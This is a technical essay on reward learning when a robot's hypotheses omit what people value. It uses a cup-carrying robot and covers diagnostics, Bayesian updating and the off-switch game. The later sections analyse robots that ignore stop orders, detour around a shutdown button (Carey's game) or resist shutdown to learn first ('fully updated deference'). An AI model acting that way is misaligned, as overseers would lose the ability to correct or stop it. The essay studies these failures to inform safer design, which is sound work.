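With ten features, the first ten choices can never reveal that the true values have been left out, whatever those values are. Milli and colleagues' check on early orders has the same weakness when there are many features. A neural network with millions of parameters would need far more choices before the omission could be detected.

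More choices of the same kind may not help either. If the laptop always stands beside the person, a weight on the laptop will still explain pushes that protect the person's chest. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs varied data, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to get variety by selecting environments and types of feedback together, based on how tightly they constrain the reward. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it selects data to reduce uncertainty about the weights, not to reveal missing features.

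The method also can't distinguish a missing value from a bad model of human error, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. A low β could mean that the robot lacks a feature, that the person is careless, or that they had fewer options than the robot assumed. Offering the same choice repeatedly can separate some of these explanations. Suppose the robot predicts an even split between two paths, and the person picks the same one 18 times out of 20. Random choice would produce a split that uneven less than once in 2,000 sets of 20, so carelessness is not a good explanation. A blocked path or a consistent misunderstanding would still produce the same pattern, and asking the person is probably the quickest way to rule those out.

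### Telling exclusion from underspecification

A robot can also be wrong about a value it can represent. A feature is underspecified if the robot measures it but the feedback so far doesn't determine its weight. For example, someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may let the cup's distance from the laptop vary, even though they care about the laptop. More feedback about the laptop would fix this, but no feedback will help if the robot lacks the feature.

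The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for neglected features by measuring how widely each feature varies across demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to each possible subset of the features, and recorded how much each feature varied when people attended to it and when they did not. The robot compares real demonstrations with these records, picks the most probable set of neglected features, and names them when it asks for new demonstrations.

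In simulations where the simulated person neglected one of four relevant features, this worked better than asking about features at random. A neglected feature did not always cause bad behaviour. When the person ignored height above the table, the robot's chosen paths scored well from the start.

With 12 real participants, the gains were small and their source was less clear. On a scale where the gap between the best and worst test paths is 1, the robot's performance rose by 0.021 after it named the neglected feature. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed participants what it would do. But when the robot named the feature, it also gave that feature extra weight in learning from the new demonstrations. Without that reweighting, performance fell by 0.017 in this condition too. When Merker and colleagues applied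 the reweighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. So the robot seems to have benefited more from knowing what the person was attending to than from any improvement in the demonstrations. Participants did report concentrating on the named feature, while those who had watched the robot often misidentified what it had got wrong.

Comparisons may be an easier way to fill the gap. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues discard what the demonstrations suggested about neglected features and ask people to choose between paths that differ in them. In simulation, the largest improvement over the standard method was 30.8 percent, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the person had neglected both their distance from a utensil and the direction it pointed. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanations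 each improved the learned reward significantly after ten questions, and they worked better together. Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8, while a separate group in the earlier study had rated that of guiding the arm at 31.7.

The diagnosis can be wrong. If the robot decides that the person neglected a feature they had taught well, it resets that feature's weight to zero and performs worse until new answers restore the weight.

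Neither method looks for features missing from its list, and participants in both studies heard the relevant objectives in advance. But targeted questions can expose an excluded feature indirectly, by preventing another feature from substituting for it. For example, once half of the cup robot's data are choices about the laptop alone, the robot predicts a push away from the chest only 51 percent of the time, while the person still makes one 88 percent of the time. After 100 pushes, that mismatch would have a probability of less than one in a billion under the robot's model, and a posterior predictive check on the pushes alone would find it.

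### Symptoms, likely causes and tests

Good predictions with a wide posterior suggest that a feature is underspecified, while bad predictions suggest that something is missing, whatever the posterior's width. The table lists the other patterns a designer may see.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The learner fails to recover a planted function that it can represent | Bug, poor approximation, vanishing mass | Repeat with more simulated feedback and a slower, more exact method |
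| It recovers planted behaviour in familiar situations but not in new ones | One feature is standing in for another | Vary the two features separately |
| The posterior piles up at the edge of the prior's range | True weight outside the range | Widen the range and refit |
| Totals match, but predictions fail for some situations | Missing interaction, missing feature, dependence on earlier events | Split the feedback by situation and compare |
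| Every hypothesis has a low β | Missing feature, careless person, wrong list of options | Repeat identical choices, then ask the person why |
| β starts high and falls as situations become more varied | A flexible class was fitting an excluded value | Check which situations brought β down |
| Predictions are good, but one weight remains uncertain | Underspecified feature | Ask comparisons that differ in that feature |
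| Every test passes | True values are in the class, or nothing so far has separated them from a stand-in | Plant new functions and try unfamiliar situations |

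## Adding value hypotheses after learning has begun

Suppose the checks have worked, and the cup robot's designer has noticed that one person pushed the arm away from their chest on 22 of 25 occasions, although the robot's model gave each push an even chance of going that way. She installs a sensor to track the person and adds distance from the body as a fourth feature. She then has to decide how probable it is that this distance matters.

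Bayes' theorem only moves probability between hypotheses that already have some, and a standard Bayesian's listed hypotheses share all of it, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016). To add a new hypothesis, the designer therefore has to replace the robot's probabilities with new ones over a larger set of hypotheses. She needs a separate rule to decide how much probability the new hypothesis gets and whether the 22 pushes count in its favour.

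### Holding some probability back

Abner Shimony, who had defended regularity in 1955, suggested in 1970 that a reasoner should always include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. A designer might give "laptop matters" and "laptop is irrelevant" 45 percent each and keep 10 percent for the catch-all. When she thinks of the body, the new hypothesis gets its share from that 10 percent. The philosopher John Earman described this as shaving new theories off the catch-all, and complained that later theories get smaller and smaller shares. If each new hypothesis gets half of what is left, the fifth starts with about 0.3 percent.

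A worse difficulty is that the catch-all has no definite likelihood. It covers people who always push the arm away, people who never do, and every rate in between, and nothing determines how to average them. If the designer sets the likelihood of a push at one half, the catch-all predicts pushes exactly as the old hypotheses do, and its probability stays at 10 percent forever. If she treats the push rate as unknown and spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, the 22 pushes favour the catch-all by about 560 to 1 and raise its probability to 98 percent. This version makes a good alarm, but it is one more specific hypothesis, about push rates, and gives the robot no information about what the person wants.

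Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both numbers blank, in an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has an unspecified prior τ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and an unspecified likelihood. Each listed hypothesis then gets

prior = (1 − τ) × its probability if one of the listed hypotheses is true

Every posterior depends on the unknowns, so the robot can't calculate how probable "laptop matters" is. But the unknowns cancel when the robot divides one listed hypothesis's posterior by another's, so it can still calculate that "laptop matters" is, say, nine times as probable as "laptop is irrelevant". The "silent" version leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn favour alternating between the two versions.

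A new hypothesis takes part of the catch-all's probability, leaving a smaller catch-all, and the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. Old evidence can then support the new hypothesis. In the paper's example, a food inspector orders five dishes and all five test positive for salmonella. She has considered a careful kitchen, where 1 percent of dishes are infected, and a careless one, where 20 percent are. Five positives have a probability of one in 10 billion in the careful kitchen and about one in 3,100 in the careless one. Then she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives that idea a probability of 1 percent and splits the rest evenly between the kitchens, the five results she already has raise it to 98 percent.

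### Whether the old feedback counts

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't reason like the inspector. His reason was that once someone knows the evidence, its probability is one with or without the new theory, so it can't raise the theory's probability. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) replies that Bayesian analysis usually compares rival hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence. By that standard, the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit strongly supported Einstein's general relativity.

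For the cup robot, it matters a lot whether the old pushes count. With a body weight of 2 per metre and β at 2, the new hypothesis implies that the person pushes the arm half a metre further away 88 percent of the time. This makes the record of 22 pushes in 25 about 3,500 times as likely as it would be if each push had an even chance. If the new hypothesis starts at 1 percent and the old pushes count, its probability rises immediately to 97 percent. If they don't count, it stays at 1 percent and needs about 14 more choices to reach even odds, which takes seven weeks at two choices a week.

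One worry is that the designer invented the hypothesis because of those pushes. In the extreme case, she could write a hypothesis that lists all 25 outcomes, which would fit perfectly and beat the old hypotheses by 34 million to one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) addresses this with the simplicity prior. A new hypothesis gets the prior it would have had at the start and is then updated on all the evidence. Listing 25 outcomes takes about 25 extra bits, and each bit halves the prior, which cancels the 34 million to one advantage. The same penalty applies to a hypothesis that wasn't made up to fit the data. If the body feature takes 100 extra bits to write, the hypothesis needs about 210 pushes to catch up, which would take two years of someone protecting their chest from hot coffee.

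In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021) proved that open-minded Bayesians lose a guarantee that ordinary Bayesians have: their predictions eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is on their list. The guarantee fails because false hypotheses, each made to fit past data, could be added endlessly. Their repair treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted past data exactly as well as the agent did, so only later data can raise its probability.

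Which policy is better probably depends on how the new hypothesis was found. If a program tries 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, on average one or two of them will match at least 22 of the 25 choices by luck, counting features that match in reverse. The program should therefore divide the new hypothesis's prior among all the features it tried. One percent shared among 10,000 candidates is one in a million each, and the 22 pushes raise that only to about 0.35 percent. A designer who thought of the body because coffee burns people tried only one idea, so she can reasonably count the old pushes in full.

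### Keeping the old ratios

Economists reached a similar rule by studying choice. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a person who becomes aware of new acts and consequences. Their main assumption is that the person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts are under consideration. This implies that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If "laptop matters" and "laptop is irrelevant" have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and a new hypothesis is given 20 percent, the old two drop to 72 and 8 percent. The rule doesn't determine the new hypothesis's probability. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out previously open possibilities.

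Lindley called adding a model in this way "extending the conversation". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows that adding a model changes the total probability of the data but not the ratios between the other models.

It's easy to apply the rule to the wrong things, though. Suppose each push away from the chest also moved the cup 10 centimetres further from the laptop, as in an earlier example. The old robot compared a laptop weight of 10 per metre with a weight of 0. With the body feature, it has four hypotheses to compare:

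| Laptop weight | Body weight | Predicted pushes | Likelihood of 22 in 25, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 88% | 3,500 |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 98% | 130 |

Before the discovery, the robot had only the first two rows. Starting from even odds, it had become 99.97 percent sure that the laptop mattered. If all four rows start equal and the robot rescores the old pushes, its confidence falls to 51 percent. The ratio between the first two rows hasn't changed, so the rule holds for those reward functions. But "the laptop matters" now covers two rows, and keeping the old odds of 3,500 to 1 in its favor would carry the original mistake into the new class.

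*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) reaches the related conclusion that its own ratio-preserving rule becomes trivial in nearly all cases when someone discovers a whole new dimension of the world. Distance from the body is such a dimension.

The designer should therefore keep the ratios between complete reward functions and recalculate everything else from the feedback. She can do that only if the robot stored its raw feedback, not just its posterior over three weights.

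### Switching to another prior after a surprise

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule unless it observes an event to which it had given a probability below a threshold. In that case, it updates a prior over priors by Bayes' rule and adopts the prior that comes out most probable.

Suppose the cup robot uses its three-feature prior and holds a four-feature prior in reserve, with a weight of one in 1,000 on the reserve. Under the three-feature prior, the probability of 22 or more pushes in 25 is about one in 13,000. If the threshold is one in 1,000, the robot consults its list of reserve priors. Under the four-feature prior, which is concentrated near the true body weight, the same event has a probability of 65 percent. Even with its low initial weight, the four-feature prior is now favored by about 8 to 1, so the robot switches to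 it.

The outcome depends on how the designer groups the feedback. If the robot applies the threshold to each push separately, it never switches, because every push has a probability of one half. If it applies the threshold to the exact sequence of 25 responses, it always consults its list, because every sequence has a probability of one in 34 million. The designer therefore has to choose a summary of the feedback, as she would for a posterior predictive check.

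The rule also requires the four-feature prior to be on the list already. An ordinary Bayesian who mixed both priors from the start would have reached a similar view without a threshold. The rule's advantage is that one can work with a single simple prior most of the time, much as Lindley advised.

Someone who changes their prior after learning has begun departs from Bayes' rule, and can then accept a set of bets that loses money in every case. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) shows that the possible losses are small if such changes are rare. This objection therefore seems minor for a robot that replaces its prior once in a year of feedback.

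### Do people obey Cromwell's rule?

Some psychologists think that people routinely raise probabilities they had set to zero. In *Quantum probability updating from zero priors (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) gave 115 students at the University of California, Irvine, a story in which someone steals a woman's jewellery. The suspects include a cleaner, a gardener, a burglar, her husband John and her 11-year-old son Chad. The students divided a 100 percent probability of guilt among the suspects, and more than three-quarters gave exactly zero to the family member the experiment focused on.

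One group then learned of a motive and rated the suspects again. In the first experiment, Chad had crashed a car and owed money for repairs. In the second, John had secret gambling debts. Another group judged how likely the motive was to be true, before and after learning that this suspect was the thief.

| Average judgement | Chad | John |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, before the motive | 1.5% | 1.6% |
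| Guilty, given the motive | 34% | 39% |
| Motive true, judged by itself | 40% | 41% |
| Motive true, given guilt | 79% | 83% |

Under Bayes' theorem, learning the motive should multiply the probability of guilt by the same factor as learning of the guilt would multiply the probability of the motive. That factor is about 2, so the probability of Chad's guilt should have risen to about 3 percent. The mismatch was significant in both experiments (p = 0.000005 and 0.000002), and remained so after Basieva and colleagues excluded students who did badly on simple attention questions.

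Basieva and colleagues account for the jumps with quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics without the physics. A belief is a vector with one component for each suspect, and the square of a component's size gives that suspect's probability. New information projects the vector onto a different direction, which can make a zero component nonzero. But they chose the direction to reproduce the students' answers, and they acknowledge that the method can produce most changes from one set of probabilities to another. The method therefore shows that this mathematics allows the jumps, but it doesn't predict when they will happen.

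They also consider other readings. A typed zero might stand for something like 0.00001, although they argue that Bayesian updating still couldn't produce such large jumps. Or students might have given 10 percent to a whole group of unlikely suspects, which could then all go to Chad. That wouldn't explain why the ratings of suspects outside the group fell, or how Chad's rating reached 34.

A simpler explanation is that students overestimated the probability of the motive when asked about it directly. If they had put the chance that Chad crashed a car and owed money at 3.5 percent instead of 40, Bayes' theorem would have raised the probability that he was the thief from 1.5 percent to 34. Chad is 11, so 3.5 percent seems more sensible, and nearly the same correction works for John. Basieva and colleagues also suggest that asking about the motive separately for each possible thief might have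 reduced the violation. Students may also have taken a sudden motive in a crime story as a hint of guilt.

None of this can explain a rise from a true zero, but a student who types 0 probably means that they can't think of a reason. An engineer who says that nobody could care how close a cup passes to a vase probably means the same. Anyone turning such answers into a prior should enter a small probability instead of zero.

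### Teaching the robot a new feature

Engineers have worked more on obtaining the missing hypothesis than on deciding what prior probability to give it. AuxDPO, for example, can keep a missing value from distorting the others, but the finished model still can't represent that value.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) has people teach a feature by moving the robot's arm. The person starts where the feature is strong and guides the arm to where it is weak, which produces a feature trace. To teach distance from the body, the person places the arm close in front of themselves and moves it away in several directions, further to the front than to the sides. A neural network then learns a function that falls along each trace, using the same noisy-choice formula that reward models use. Training also pushes all traces towards the same starting value and the same final value.

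Traces are efficient feedback. If training compares every pair of points within a trace, ten traces of 20 points each give 1,900 comparisons about a single feature, whereas a push mixes several features.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes two uses of the method. When a robot learns from corrections, it asks for traces if it detects that its features can't explain a push, then adapts its reward to include the new feature. When it learns from demonstrations, people teach it each feature separately before they demonstrate how to combine them. In a user study with a simulated seven-joint arm, participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive. The learned rewards also worked better in new situations than those of a network trained directly on the raw state.

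The network can learn only from what the robot records, which here is the arm's state and the positions of objects. If those records omit the person, even a hundred traces leading away from the person's chest will teach the network something else or nothing.

A trace can also be ambiguous, because moving the arm away from the person may also move it away from the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) therefore keep the robot's motion fixed and have the person rearrange the scene until that motion is acceptable. Only an object has moved, so the edit must concern that object. People make these edits in extended reality, where they can safely put a virtual arm in bad positions or swap an empty cup for a full one.

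Ngui and colleagues tested several networks on three tasks. The most consistent network scores the arm's relation to each object separately, using the distance between them, the object's type, and properties such as whether it is open or hot.

When the robot had to avoid a laptop with a cup beside it, no network could learn from arm movements that the laptop was the reason. With edits that moved the laptop away, the network that didn't model relations between objects learned roughly the right feature, while the networks that did marked too wide an area as bad. The networks that modelled relations did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The 2020 method failed to link the feature to the laptop in the first task and couldn't distinguish open cups from closed ones in the second.

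For the cup robot, an edit could distinguish between the two explanations in the table of four hypotheses. If the person moves the laptop across the room and still dislikes the path, the laptop wasn't the reason. But the evidence is preliminary, because Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study. They also entered the object properties by hand, so the robot can't learn that someone dislikes noisy objects unless "noisy" is on the list.

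### Goals proposed in words

A language model can propose hypotheses without a fixed list of features. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, start from assistance games, in which a person knows their goal and a machine must infer it while helping. Earlier versions draw that goal from a set fixed in advance. In the paper's version, Open-Universe Assistance Games, the person has a changing set of goals expressed in ordinary language, such as "vanilla cake for 12" and, later, "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals the machine has satisfied.

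Exact inference is impossible here, so they approximate it with an algorithm called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person only implied. In one version, it then compares pairs of sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A clear win adds two points to the winner's win score and two to the loser's loss score, and ties count for one point each. GOOD estimates each set's win rate as

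(win score + 1) / (win score + loss score + 2)

It acts on a set when this estimate is at least 85 percent and its variance is at most 0.02, and it deletes a set whose loss score reaches five. Three clear wins without a loss are enough for it to act, but a set with one clear loss needs eight clear wins. Every new set starts at 50 percent, however odd it is, so the estimate is a score based on wins and losses, not a posterior probability.

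Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, using language models to simulate the users and judge the results. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that used the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. On a subset of the shopping and robot tasks, the automatic judge's scores correlated closely with human scores (0.99 for shopping carts and 0.85 for robot actions).

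A smaller test, with 30 five-option multiple-choice questions, better shows how missing hypotheses limit pairwise comparison. When the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison picked one of them every time, while simpler ways of asking the model succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When a model generated the candidates, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33 percent of the time, no better than the alternatives. Missing candidates can't explain the whole drop, because the questions were also hard, and a model answering them directly got only 37 percent right.

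The methods leave different gaps:

| Method | Who notices that something is missing | What the newcomer starts with | What the method can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded Bayesianism | Someone outside the model | A share of the catch-all | The new hypothesis itself |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Someone outside the model | A share that the rule leaves open | The new hypothesis itself |
| Ortoleva's rule | The agent, after an improbable event | Its weight in the prior over priors | A prior that isn't on the list |
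| Feature traces | The robot, from a push it can't explain | A learned feature, but no stated prior | A feature that depends on unrecorded things |
| Environment edits | The person, who dislikes a path | A learned feature, but no stated prior | A property that nobody entered |
| GOOD | The language model, from the conversation | A win rate of 50 percent | A goal that neither the person nor the model puts into words |

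GOOD compares new goals against the earlier conversation, so it automatically takes old feedback into account. With traces and edits, the designer has to refit the weights to stored feedback. But GOOD's reward weights every goal equally, so it can't represent how many seconds of delay a person would accept to keep coffee farther from their chest.

Language models can propose missing facts as well as missing values, and facts are easier to check. In Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, a model might suggest that there is a plate in the fridge, and the robot then plans to open the fridge and look. A robot can't confirm by looking that someone minds hot coffee near their chest. It has to ask them, or offer two paths that differ only in how close the coffee comes to their chest and see which one they choose.

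## Deciding how the system should act when its hypotheses may all be wrong

The cup robot's designer has added distance from the body, but she can't be sure that nothing else is missing, and the robot has to keep carrying cups in the meantime. How much harm an omission does depends on how the robot uses its hypotheses and how hard it optimises.

### Why stronger optimisation makes an omission worse

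Suppose the laptop and the person's chest are a metre apart, and the cup has to pass between them. The person cares about both distances, and a centimetre matters more to them when the cup is already close. One function with this shape is

true value = ln(distance from laptop) + ln(distance from chest)

with both distances in metres. The original robot measures only the first distance, so it prefers whichever path is furthest from the laptop.

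| Distance from laptop | Distance from chest | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 70 cm | −1.56 |
| 50 cm | 50 cm | −1.39 |
| 90 cm | 10 cm | −2.41 |
| 99 cm | 1 cm | −4.62 |
| 99.9 cm | 0.1 cm | −6.91 |

A crude planner that starts at 30 centimetres and reaches only 50 helps the person, but a better planner brings the cup within a centimetre of their chest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of the world's attributes, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise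 one that the proxy includes.

That may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given utility must be compact.) Second, the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, as the two distances do here.

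Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 2 each, while the other two start at about 6.8, giving a total utility of 17.6. Optimising the proxy can raise utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, but optimising it further lowers utility to 14.1 as diversity and well-being fall to zero. Utility stops falling there only because this version doesn't let attributes go below zero.

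Averaging the robot's hypotheses or planning for the worst one doesn't prevent this, because all the hypotheses leave out the chest. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

Strong optimisation can also magnify a small error about something the robot does measure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions that slightly reward something that is useful only as a means. Suppose each delivered cup is worth 100, and each delivery takes 1,000 steps, 100 of them with a full cup in hand. Delivering cups is then worth an average of 0.1 per step. If the learned function adds 0.2 for every step spent holding a full cup, delivering scores an average of 0.12 per step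 and holding one cup forever scores 0.2, so the robot never delivers. The person loses 0.1 per step, which is well within the 2δ bound from earlier but is all the value the robot could have provided.

### The off-switch argument

A robot whose hypotheses may all be wrong should at least let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that a robot uncertain about the reward has a reason to allow this.

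In their game, the robot is considering an action with utility U for the person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person allows it exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting filters out the harmful cases. When the action looks good on average,

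gain from waiting = P(U is negative) × average loss when U is negative

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. Asking adds 8 because it avoids a 40 percent chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20. If Rob instead believes that the utility lies between −10 and 90, asking is only slightly better, with an expected utility of 40.5 compared with 40 for booking at once.

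The argument is appealing because nobody has to write a special rule about off switches. The robot waits because, as far as it can tell, waiting serves the person.

### What the robot has to believe

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's initial belief about the utility U matches the distribution that U is actually drawn from, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption explicit by having Nature draw the utility from a distribution that both players know.

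A robot that gives zero probability to U being negative expects to gain nothing by waiting. The original cup robot is in this position if it is sure the person likes speed and is considering a short cut past the person's chest that saves time without changing any of the distances it measures. If the person were perfectly rational, the robot would be indifferent between waiting and acting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot expects to lose by waiting.

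A small positive probability may not be enough either. Suppose the short cut is worth 1 to someone who doesn't mind it and −4 to someone who does. With β at 2, the first person allows it 88 percent of the time and the second almost never. Waiting is better only if the robot assigns at least a 3 percent probability to the person minding. If it assigns a probability of one in a million, it takes the short cut without asking, just as it would if the probability were zero.

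For bell-shaped beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, on average, and c is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, and human error counts against it. That can be reasonable. As they point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

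A designer could make the robot more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In one set of simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth shows that even a small chance of human error can make Rob do better by acting without asking Alice. Suppose Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, but that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really wants with probability ε, since Rob might mishear her or she might be deceiving herself. Asking and obeying her is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 from booking at once if ε is above about 1.2 percent. If Rob may listen and then decide for itself, it never does worse by listening, but with ε at 2 percent it books the hotel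 whatever she says.

Neth also notes that an agent may prefer to avoid information if its decision rule gives special weight to bad outcomes, or if it doubts that it will update correctly. The more serious problem for value learning is that designers must specify a good prior once signals can be misleading. The off-switch argument was supposed to spare them from specifying the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think that specifying a good prior is easier.

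### Carey's game

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a game in which the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action therefore either gains 2 or loses 50, and only the person knows which. The person first gives an order, which the robot treats as evidence about θ.

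In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's formula for the risky action is 2 + 52θ. This robot expects to gain either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It can learn θ perfectly and still do harm, because the mistake is in the form of the reward function.

The sign error and the harmful value of θ occur together 5 percent of the time. The loss is then 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 1.45, so the average is at best about −1.05.

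Adding a stop button halfway through the risky action makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot values stopping at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54, so it continues. The button does help if the robot is built to stop whenever the person presses it. The person can then always order the safe action and press stop if the robot takes the risky one instead. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

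This lasts until the robot finds a route to the same outcome that avoids the point where the person can stop it. A faulty robot prefers that route, and the expected loss is again 2.5. Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots shut down too, and the person gets nothing. The second gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to earn by continuing. The robot then stays on the ordinary route if the detour slightly lowers its reward, but takes the detour if it slightly raises its reward, for example by letting it reuse the button's parts.

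Carey picked the 10 percent for the example, not as an estimate of how often such errors occur. His wider argument, which doesn't depend on that number, is that a shutdown button is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't rely on the prior, reward function and list of actions being free of errors. He also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' proposed check on early orders: a robot that confuses stopping with another action may predict every order correctly and still never stop. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

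### Fully updated deference

An uncertain robot waits because the person's decision gives it information. The objection known as fully updated deference is that if the robot can get the same information another way, it no longer needs to let the person stop it. If Rob could work out Alice's exact preferences from her past reviews, that would also be worth 18, and once Rob had read them, waiting for her would add nothing. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can learn first and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, because in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

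According to Astral Codex Ten, the objection came from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, as a response to CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Defenders of the uncertain robot reply that the objection depends on a bad prior. The standard example involves an AI that considers three utility functions, none of which is the true one. They argue that a capable AI would eventually learn the true function if its prior were broad enough to include it. If that AI then judged that shutting down would be bad for people, it would probably be right, and its refusal to shut down would do no harm.

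Carey's game can be used to test the reply. Suppose the robot with the sign error gives some probability to the correct sign and plays repeatedly with θ at its harmful value. Suppose also that people give the wrong order one time in 200 and that their mistakes are independent. The robot's odds that the risky action is harmful then grow by a factor of 199 with each order for the safe action.

| Prior probability of the correct sign | First order the robot obeys | Loss before that |
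|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1st | 0 |
| One in a million | 3rd | 100 |
| 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 14th | 650 |
| 0 | none | no limit |

The objection holds fully in the last row, where more orders never change the robot's mind and more intelligence only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. The reply works in the first row. "Broad enough" has to mean more than "above zero" because, in the middle rows, the robot would do damage before it learned the truth, and one ignored order may be enough if that damage is permanent.

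Sometimes the true reward function has a reasonable prior, but no behaviour distinguishes it from a rival, as in the earlier example of the person who reliably chooses the worse option. The robot then stays uncertain forever, but it expects to learn nothing from further observation, so it acts on the average of the remaining hypotheses as if that were a fixed reward function. A prior over every computable utility function doesn't solve this, because the robot's model of human error may still be wrong.

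A robot can even start out deferring for the wrong reason. Suppose the original cup robot lets people stop it because it is uncertain about the laptop. After a few hundred choices it is confident about the laptop, so it no longer has a reason to defer, even though it has still never considered the chest. The reply is right about an agent whose prior and model of human error are both good, but a person needs the off switch most when either is bad.

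### Asking, ignoring and holding steady

Another policy is to stop and ask when no hypothesis explains what the person is doing, for instance when every hypothesis has a low β. The trigger has to be separate from the robot's expected reward, because if the robot calculates the value of an answer about the chest using only hypotheses that ignore the chest, it gets zero and never asks. The policy also fails when a wrong hypothesis that stands in for the missing one, such as a large weight on the laptop, explains the pushes well. Stopping must also be safe, and it may not be if the robot is holding hot coffee over someone's lap.

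The robot can also decline to learn from input it can't explain, as Bobu and colleagues' method does, which protects the weights it has already learned. But a push is both evidence about values and an order to move. A robot may reasonably ignore the push as evidence if it still moves, but ignoring it as an order too is dangerous.

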